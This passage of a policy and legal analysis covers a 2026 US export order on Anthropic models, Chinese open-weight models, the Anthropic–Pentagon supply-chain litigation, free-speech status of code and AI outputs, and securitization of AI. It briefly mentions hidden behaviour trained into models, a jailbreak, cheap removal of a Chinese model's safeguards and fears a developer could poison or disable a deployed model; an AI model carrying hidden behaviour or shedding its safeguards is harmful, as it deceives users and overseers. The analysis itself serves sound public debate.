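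Allied politicians reacted angrily to the shutdown. French politicians from the far right to the far left treated it as proof of dependence on the United States, and many in Europe called it a "kill switch". Christakis disputes that it was intended as one. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans, and he thinks the foreign-person wording came from the only legal tool they had ready. His argument about motive is good, but a European hospital would be just as dependent on Washington's decisions whatever the motive.

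It is harder to show that the order changed what allies and foreign companies do. Bracy, and Graylin and Rosenwasser, describe several moves towards alternatives:

| Response | Type | Could the June order have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU technological sovereignty package | Proposal | No, the Commission proposed it before the order |
| Canada's national AI strategy | Announced plan | No, it also came before the order |
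| Rio de Janeiro's model, built on Alibaba's Qwen | Released model | Perhaps the timing; it came out within days |
| Japan's Sakana Fugu Ultra | Released model | The marketing mentions export controls, but development probably began earlier |
| Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to models | Measured change, from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026 | Very little, since the authors reported it on 1 July |

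Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of the timing was coincidence. That may be true of the announcements, but OpenRouter's figures show developers moving to Chinese models well before the order, probably because of price and performance. Those figures cover only OpenRouter's customers. The order may have given governments another reason to do the same, but only purchasing data from 2027 or later can show whether it did.

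### Barring Chinese models from American companies

Restricting who may use American models also raises the question of whether Americans should use foreign ones. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). The investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

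In the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026), the chairs compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs argue that models will be even harder to trace because anyone can adapt and rename them.

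Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, listing the models used in each product, and building an American open-weight alternative. None of these is law. Some government departments already ban Chinese models, but companies may use them, according to a July CNBC story quoted on Slashdot. Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open models over the summer and decided against it.

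The Huawei comparison is only partly convincing. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy of Kimi that an American company runs on its own servers, or read the prompts sent to it. Behaviour hidden in the model during training is a more serious worry, and the chairs warn that ordinary tests may miss it. Companies could also become dependent on future versions, and some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

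A ban would do little about hacking, because attackers could still download the models. The chairs describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model. They also say that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs only a few thousand dollars in computing power. In their view, it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry still estimates a lag of six to seven months, but the chairs rely on Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview, which puts the lag at five.

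American companies would also need a substitute. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model trails the best Chinese one by about three months, and closed models usually cost more. Foreign developers face the same choice. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission, reports that developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March. An American open-weight model would help both groups, but adversaries could download it too.

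### The case for and against denial

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denying models to rivals cannot keep the United States ahead. Their main evidence is that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed after three years of tightening chip restrictions. They think the restrictions may have pushed China to build cheaper systems and give them away. They add that when a service is cut off overnight, every foreign customer learns that American AI is a risk. They also argue that controls on chips and models cannot affect China's lead in areas such as batteries, robots and rare earths.

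The gap between American and Chinese models might have narrowed faster without chip controls, so its narrowing doesn't prove that the controls failed. Chinese developers themselves have complained about the chip shortage. Anthropic argued in February that Chinese progress that looks independent came partly from distilling American models, and that distillation at that scale itself requires advanced chips. If so, the gap is narrow partly because Chinese developers got around the restrictions, which is a reason to restrict access better. But this argument depends on how much distillation contributed, which nobody has measured.

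The most defensible argument for denying access is that it could delay the spread of capabilities by a few months, even though it can't prevent it. Graylin and Rosenwasser concede that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor a real advantage against fragile financial systems if its safeguards failed. A five-month delay would provide only a temporary advantage, but it would be very valuable if banks used the time to fix their worst flaws. However, the banks, including foreign ones, would need the model during those months, so the argument supports limited release to trusted partners in several countries much better than it supports a ban on foreign persons.

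Reinsch's CSIS column describes the same problem for export controls in general. Controls that are too loose let adversaries acquire military capabilities, but excessive controls deprive American companies of the revenue they need for their next products and encourage buyers to develop or choose alternatives. He thinks hawks wrongly assume that American technology will always be better, while those who want to sell it everywhere ignore how much will end up in China and Russia. He writes that leakage mattered less when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind. He also doubts that technical safeguards can be a permanent fix, and resorts to the advice to "run faster".

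Developing AI faster would help against a rival state if the lead lets the United States build better defences or weapons first. It would help less against criminals, because if open models stay about five months behind the frontier, faster progress also brings each new hacking ability to the public sooner, and defenders still have only about five months to patch.

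## National security claims in court

A judge reviewing a restriction on an AI model would probably not weigh the evidence on whether the restriction improves security. Courts usually accept the government's forecasts about foreign threats, and export law removes most of the ordinary grounds for challenging an agency. A company that thinks an order is ineffective therefore usually has to argue that the government lacked the power to issue it or violated the Constitution.

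### What a security justification changes

A company that objects to a federal agency's decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The APA requires agencies to take public comments on most new rules and lets courts set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions (roughly, those the agency cannot reasonably explain from the evidence it had). But ECRA exempts the government's work under the statute from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). This is one reason BIS could put its November chip rule into effect before taking comments.

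Despite the exemption, BIS must offer a formal hearing before it fines anyone. Courts can also hear constitutional claims, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be very clear if it means to bar such claims, and section 4821 mentions only the APA.

A company can also claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but this is very hard to prove. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard such a claim from Changji Esquel, a textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. The company argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human-rights reasons. The court refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that BIS had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared claims of this kind to a "Hail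 Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

A judge reviewing the June 2026 order could conclude that BIS had misread the word "export" and still uphold the letter, because the mistake was not obvious enough. Anthropic might do better to argue that the government never formally identified the technology, which section 4817 of ECRA requires.

Courts also defer to the government on facts. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government punish people for teaching peaceful dispute resolution to terrorist groups, largely because it accepted official judgments about how such groups use outside help. But the Court added that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (Foretek, 2026) reports that nearly 150 former judges made a similar point in support of Anthropic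 this year.

The government can also show classified evidence to the judge alone, so the company has to guess what it must rebut. Courts have responded by requiring the government to disclose the unclassified evidence. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court held that unless the Pentagon can show a specific need for urgency, it must warn a company before listing it, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing. The same month, in an opinion by Judge Garcia (2026), the court partly reversed a ruling against the drone maker DJI, which had challenged its place on the same list.

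*Hesai* would help Anthropic because the company says it received only verbal evidence before the June order. The government would reply that a new jailbreak in a model already on sale was a real emergency.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The best test of these principles so far is a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

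On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (whose department now calls itself the Department of War) gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

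Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

Hegseth had used two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers. An analysis in Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either. Section 3252 of title 10 covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, covers federal purchasing more broadly. Hickey (2026) writes in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, where a company has 60 days to file. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March.

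On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything in the California case. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, because the announcements attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology", and because Michael had written in a memo that the risk grew when the company became hostile "through the press". She also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond.

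The government's technical case had largely failed by then. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. It argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and decides when to install it.

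Lin also found procedural faults. Nobody had explained why milder measures would not work, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, rather than from the intelligence official named in the regulations. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude.

**The D.C. Circuit ruling.** A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had ample support for treating continued use of Claude as a risk covered by the 2018 law. Clearinghouse's database entry on the case quotes the majority as saying that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". The majority considered it his job to weigh the risks of a new technology.

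Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. According to Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic *did* fit the definition, but that would have supported the majority, so the summary presumably omits a "not". Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer had argued at the May hearing that the law required Hegseth to look for less intrusive measures first, and that the Pentagon could have just stopped buying a model it disliked.

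### Why the two courts disagreed

The courts reviewed different government actions under different laws, so their rulings conflict less than they appeared to in the headlines. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) describes a filing in which the government called the designations "distinct agency actions."

| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
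| Acts under review | Trump's and Hegseth's announcements, plus the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Who must pose the risk of sabotage | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Evidence | The Pentagon's record, plus sworn statements and emails | Mainly the Pentagon's record, with classified material allowed |
| What prompted the action | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms |
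| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

The definitions probably mattered a lot. Lin had to ask whether an American company that openly refuses a contract term is an adversary, and it is hard to see how it could be. Under the 2018 law, the Pentagon could skip that question. The law also lets an agency act before giving notice when it finds an urgent national security need. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, describes the majority as upholding an immediate exclusion on those grounds.

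The formal standard of review explains less of the difference between the rulings, because both courts could set aside an arbitrary decision. They differed in how much explanation they demanded. In April, the D.C. Circuit judges declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict. Lin compared the Pentagon's conduct with its stated fears and found that they did not match.

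The courts also disagreed about motive. The April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms rather than to its speech. The headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) draws the same contrast. Lin was reviewing the President's and Hegseth's announcements, which contain most of the angriest language.

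One disagreement remains. Even the 2018 law requires that somebody pose a risk of sabotage or manipulation, and Lin found no articulable reason to expect it from Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to think that a company that openly stated its objections would secretly tamper with its product.

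Critics of the D.C. Circuit majority focus on its reading of the statute. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what counts as a risk.

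Both rulings can be in effect at once. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects much of Anthropic's other business with agencies and contractors.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same panel or the full court. The company says the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. The request was still pending in mid-November.

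### Which claims would work against an export order

Anthropic made five claims in California, and export law would have changed its chances considerably.

| Claim | Result in California | Available against an order under ECRA? |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's actions broke the statute and were arbitrary (APA) | Won | No |
| Agencies imposed sanctions without legal authority (section 558 of the APA) | Won against most of the agencies that acted | No |
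| Retaliation for speech | Won | Yes |
| No notice or chance to respond | Won | Yes |
| The President acted beyond his powers | Lost | Yes, in a similar form |

Two of the four winning claims would no longer be available. The losing claim concerned the President's constitutional powers, so it is an imperfect guide to a claim that BIS exceeded its authority under ECRA, but it shows that such arguments achieve little even before a sympathetic judge.

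Retaliation would also be harder to prove. Officials were already annoyed with Anthropic in June, but in the main public defence of the order, White House adviser David Sacks focused on a jailbreak and made no complaint like Hegseth's about "Silicon Valley ideology".

The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters more than Lin's for future export cases. It binds the federal trial court in Washington, where Legion LegalTech sued over the June order, whereas no other court has to follow Lin, a trial judge in California. The government could cite the D.C. Circuit's ruling to argue that officials may act on predictions about a technology that nobody fully understands.

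### Encryption code and gun files

Lin's ruling protected what Anthropic said about its models but did not decide whether a model, or anything it writes, is speech. The closest cases on that question are about computer files that the government treated as weapons or other controlled exports.

In the 1990s the government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and publishing it online counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California ruled for him by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking) because officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and their decisions were not subject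 to review by a court. The court then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place, so the *Bernstein* opinion is well known but not binding.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The appeals court, whose ruling is binding in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. It added that code also has a function, which the government may regulate if it shows that the harms are real rather than conjectural. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed that test.

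A trial court in Washington, D.C., had been less sympathetic in 1996. The State Department had let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book containing encryption code but not a disk with the same code. The judge assumed that the disk was speech but still upheld the restriction, because the government was concerned with what the code did, not the ideas it expressed.

The gun-file cases began in 2013, when the State Department told the company Defense Distributed to take down plans for a 3-D-printed pistol. In 2016, a federal appeals court voted two to one not to let the company put them back while the case continued. The majority thought the possible permanent damage to national security outweighed a temporary loss of speech rights. It did not decide whether the files were protected speech. The dissenting judge called the restriction a prior restraint.

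The government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication. Several states then sued to stop the files from spreading, and when the government moved control of them to the Commerce Department, the states challenged that too. In 2021 an appeals court ruled against the states, holding that Congress had barred APA review and citing ECRA's exemption among other provisions. The exemption thus protected a decision to loosen controls, so it does not always help those who want stricter ones.

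### From source code to weights

These cases apply most directly to the code that people write to train a model. Programmers read and learn from this code, as Junger's students would have done. If BIS banned an American researcher from publishing training code, which the June order did not do, the researcher would have a serious First Amendment claim.

The First Amendment argument is harder to make for model weights, because no person writes them line by line and nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. Alan Rozenshtein argued in a 2024 essay that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute models, mainly because people use weights to run a system and not to communicate with each other. He also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, so he doesn't simply side with the government. Supporters of open models reply that researchers publish weights to report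 a result, and that other researchers examine them to learn how the model works.

The reply is stronger for some releases than others. A university that publishes a small model with a paper is plainly taking part in a scientific exchange, while a company that sends a closed model's weights to a customer's data centre is delivering a product. A court could protect the university's release and not the company's without deciding that all weights are speech. Under *Junger*, the government could still regulate what the university's model does if it could prove a real danger.

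### Outputs and the people who read them

A model's replies look more like speech, because they are usually sentences. The dispute is about whose speech they are.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects AI outputs. They reasoned that companies shape what their models produce, and that users have their own right to receive information even if the models have no rights. Peter Salib took the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He thinks an output is not the developer's expression, because the developer does not know what its model will produce for a particular user and usually does not mean to say it. He also worries that full protection would block safety rules.

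Courts have barely begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared to hold at that stage that it was. She allowed the chatbot's developer to assert its users' rights.

The users' rights are probably the better argument against an order like the one in June, because a court could accept that argument without finding that the model's output has a speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court relied on the rights of mail recipients to strike down a law that required Americans to request delivery of communist propaganda sent from abroad. A person had written that mail, however, and a critic like Salib could say that the right to receive speech does not cover a model's output if that output is not speech.

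The argument also protects some users and not others:

- **The nurse in Toronto** has no claim of her own, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners abroad do not have First Amendment rights. Anthropic might still claim a right to speak to her.
- **The Indian student in Ohio** has a claim, since the First Amendment protects foreigners living in the United States.
- **The American in Lisbon** keeps her rights as a citizen while abroad.
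- **An American at home** lost access in June, but the order did not require this. The government would blame Anthropic's decision to shut the models down for everyone. Anthropic would answer that it had no other practical way to comply.

If a court found that the order restricted speech, it would probably ask whether the order served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Courts usually apply this test to rules aimed at what something does rather than what it expresses. The June order looks weak on this test because it stopped the student in Ohio from asking about anything, even though Amazon's report was about hacking. Requiring a licence only for replies that contain working attack code would be much easier to defend.

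The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law restricted speech but deferred to predictions about what China might do with users' data. Congress, however, had passed that law after years of hearings and given the company 270 days to find a buyer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter took effect at once and gave little explanation, so even a judge who respects security predictions might want a more careful prediction than the letter offers.

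### What no court has decided

Legion dropped its suit when the order ended, so no judge has ruled on these claims for an AI model under export control. Courts have not settled whether BIS exceeded its authority under ECRA, whether Anthropic was entitled to written evidence before the order took effect, or whether access to a model involves speech. A court would also have to decide whether a customer can bring these claims, since the letter was addressed only to Anthropic.

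These questions may stay open because an order can end before a court rules on it. Lin issued a preliminary injunction only 17 days after Anthropic sued, but the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to rule, even on an expedited schedule. The June order lasted 18 days, and Legion did not sue until the eleventh day. Anthropic has the most at stake and the best access to evidence, but it has promised to cooperate with a government that can reimpose the restrictions. The next challenge may therefore have to come from a customer with fewer resources, against an order that lasts longer.

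## What it means to treat AI as a security matter

Judges defer more to the government once it says that an AI model threatens national security. Political scientists use securitization theory to explain how issues come to be treated as security matters. To securitize an issue is to present it as a threat so grave that it justifies measures outside ordinary politics.

### Securitization theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They kept the traditional idea that security is about survival, but Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they applied it to environmental, economic, societal and political issues as well as military ones. They also studied how people turn an issue into a security matter instead of asking which threats are real. Their analysis looks for four things:

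- **The securitizing actor** declares the threat, and is usually a political leader or official.
- **The audience** has to accept the claim. It may be the public, a parliament or other officials.
- **The referent object** is what the actor wants to protect, such as a state or an economy.
- **The exceptional measures** are what the threat supposedly justifies, such as secrecy or skipping the usual procedure.

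Declaring something a security issue is only a "securitizing move". It becomes a security issue when the audience accepts the move, according to the political scientists Léonard and Kaunert's summary of the theory. The government doesn't have to take exceptional measures. In a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, quoted in Stritzel (2007), the shared understanding of a threat only has to "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures".

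The theory treats the declaration as a speech act, meaning that saying the words performs an action. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the book's comparison with making a bet or naming a ship. Saying that a government has securitized AI therefore doesn't imply that the threat is false. However, Buzan and his co-authors generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, because emergencies cut debate short.

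The June 2026 order fits the theory awkwardly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was the actor, US national security was the referent object, and the measure was a worldwide licence requirement with no interagency review. But the audience is hard to identify, because Lutnick sent a private letter on a Friday and David Sacks made the public case for it the next day. Later scholars, often called the Paris School, focus more on officials' routine work than on dramatic speeches, and their approach seems to fit better. BIS had been sending is-informed letters for years under a power Congress gave it, but this one was exceptional in how many people it covered.

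Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, recently used much more alarming language than Lutnick did in his letter, but so far it has led to nothing like the June order. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point and that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He proposed an ordinary diplomatic measure, an agreement among the G20 countries.

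### Security risks, security powers and security language

People who call AI a security matter can mean at least three things, and they often run them together:

- **A security risk** is a way in which AI could contribute to serious harm to a country or its people, such as a cyberattack on a hospital.
- **A security power** is an agency or a law that exists to deal with such threats, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) or export control.
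- **Security language for another purpose** uses the threat to win support for something else, such as a subsidy or lighter regulation.

Any of these can occur without the others. Burnham told the committee that November had more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. If so, these attacks are a security risk whether an intelligence agency or a civilian office deals with them.

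A useful check is to replace the word "security" with the specific harm and see whether the argument still works.

An official can fully justify pre-release cyber testing by saying "we want to know whether this model can break into a bank." The risk doesn't determine which agency should do the testing. The NSA helps lead it in the United States under Executive Order 14409, while Britain uses a civilian institute. The choice of agency affects who sees the results and who can challenge them, but it doesn't by itself change how safe the bank is.

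**A ban on foreign users** fits a security rationale less well. Export law is a security power, and the risk named in Lutnick's letter, that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, is real. But that risk is a reason to keep out spies, not every foreigner. The mismatch doesn't prove that the government was using security language for another purpose.

Arguments against domestic AI rules that cite **a race with China** usually don't involve any security power. In December 2025, for example, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, citing a race between the United States and its adversaries. The order gave Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as an example of a bad state law. The argument implies that rules on software for decisions such as hiring and lending would help China overtake the United States.

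The argument about China holds only if the rule slows down work that matters to the race. Suppose a rule costs a developer $50 million a year, and the developer spends $10 billion a year on AI. That is half a percent of its spending, or less than two days' worth. Supporters of a strict limit on training runs, however, would need a serious answer to the argument. People who make the argument may sincerely believe it, so the weakness of their case against a particular rule is better evidence than guesses about their motives.

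### How scholars have applied the theory to AI

The most detailed recent study, Guo and Zhang's *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), examines why governments that all talk about AI safety regulate AI so differently. It draws on official texts from the EU, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, including the EU AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

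They moved a window of 15 words or terms through the texts and recorded which terms appeared together. They then scored each pair with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information:

score = ln(p(x,y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))) ÷ −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain one term, p(y) the share that contain the other, and p(x,y) the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 means neither appears without the other. Suppose "safety" appears in 1 percent of windows and "health" in 2 percent. By chance, both would appear in 0.02 percent. If both appear in 0.4 percent, they appear together 20 times as often as expected, and the score is about 0.54.

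The term most closely associated with safety was "health" (0.517) in the EU texts, "robustness" (0.383) in the American texts, and "stability" (0.242) in the Chinese texts. The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. Guo and Zhang conclude that, although the three governments use the same vocabulary, the EU regulates AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure linked to social order.

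This is reasonable evidence that "safety" means different things to different governments, but much weaker evidence about securitization. Word counts don't show who declared a threat, whether an audience accepted it or what exceptional measures followed, and Guo and Zhang largely assume that all three governments have securitized AI. Their choice of texts weakens the evidence further. The EU AI Act excludes military and national security uses, so it can hardly show how European governments treat them, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Guo and Zhang also exempted some terms, including "safety", from the filter that removed weak links, which may make those terms look more central than they are.

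*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) is a conceptual paper about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of mental work). It predicts that officials will find AI easier to securitize where people have no direct experience that contradicts the claimed threat. People who use a chatbot every day have some idea of what it can do, but hardly anyone has seen an AI plan a war. The paper also expects securitization to succeed more often if AI gains decisive military uses, states move development into classified programmes, and rivalry between countries has already made people receptive.

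The reaction to the June order partly fits the prediction about experience. Some of the strongest opposition came from security professionals, who deal with software flaws every day. But many of them also wanted the tool back, so experience may not be the main reason for their opposition.

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), Jinghan Zeng drew on Chinese policy and public debate to argue that the central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, researchers and the public. On this account, the government used security language partly to get people to invest in AI, which is nearly the opposite of restricting it.

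### The renamed and new institutes

Britain and the United States both created AI safety institutes in November 2023 and renamed them in 2025. Germany created its institute through its National Security Council.

| Institute | Earlier remit | Added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (renamed February 2025) | Risks from frontier models, ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of human control | A team on criminal misuse; closer work with the Home Office and the defence ministry's laboratory | Bias and freedom of speech |
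| US CAISI (renamed June 2025) | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | Testing of foreign models; tracking of international competition; opposition to "burdensome" foreign regulation | Individual rights, and "safety" in the name |
| German institute (June to August 2026) | Mainly the effects of advanced models on cybersecurity | Wider safety questions; AI's opportunities; sharing findings with business and civil society | Nothing so far |

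Peter Kyle, then Britain's Technology Secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of Parliament's science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but it also quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had already been doing little on bias or freedom of speech. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

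Critics objected for different reasons. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI, who thought the government was turning from safety to national security. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain wanted to use frontier AI in defence, where the models' own vulnerabilities could endanger national security. Better testing of other people's models would not remove this worry, because it concerns the government's own use of AI.

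The institute has kept more of its old remit than its new name might suggest. Ten days after the announcement, a minister warned in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In November 2026 the institute wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had become a much closer prospect. It also studies how AI persuades people, and its website features an experiment on this published in *Science*. The clearest loss is work on bias. The institute has been told not to focus on whether a model gives some patients worse advice, for example, though it can study whether the model helps someone hack a hospital.

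The government has since moved the institute closer to the prime minister. In July, it transferred the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute's mission statement now refers to "the risks posed by advanced AI" and mentions security only in the institute's name. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), referred to both safety and security and promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

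The American institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, contains neither "safety" nor "security", but Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Some of this was not new, because the old institute had set up a task force on national security testing in November 2024. He also gave it the job of resisting foreign regulation, which is a matter of trade policy rather than safety.

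In the same announcement, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. A year later he signed the June order on national security grounds. The two positions are consistent if he thought the earlier claims were false and his own was true. But his complaint shows that opponents of AI regulation, as well as its supporters, accuse the other side of misusing security language.

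**Germany.** On 8 June 2026, the National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided to set up an AI security institute. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, the aim was to assess how advanced models affect German cybersecurity. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity office, the BSI, had done this work until then. The council also ordered a review of Germany's laws on emergency supplies and preparedness. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) explains that AI security had gained attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Claude Mythos against the country's financial system.

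Its remit began to widen within three months. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version combines the BSI, for security, with the Federal Network Agency, for safety. The government plans a broader institute in a second phase. Interest groups want it to cover biological, chemical and nuclear risks and loss of control, while industry associations want to leave consumer protection, labour law and AI ethics to existing bodies. German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, so the British argument over the name would be hard to have in German.

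The institute will have no regulatory powers, but the Federal Network Agency helps enforce the EU AI Act. Pralle and colleagues worry that developers may refuse to share unreleased models if the agency could use what it learns against them. They suggest that the institute pass on only general findings. That would protect its access but make it harder to act on a serious problem in one company's model. Wählisch notes that the government has not yet decided what happens when researchers find such a problem.

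### Security exemptions in European law

Under American export law, the government invokes security to restrict what a private company may do, whereas European AI law exempts users from certain rules when their purpose is security.

Under the EU treaties, national security remains the responsibility of each member state. Article 2(3) of the AI Act therefore leaves the member states' powers in this area unaffected. It also excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. Both provisions apply regardless of the type of entity involved, so a private company doing military work gets the same exclusion as an army.

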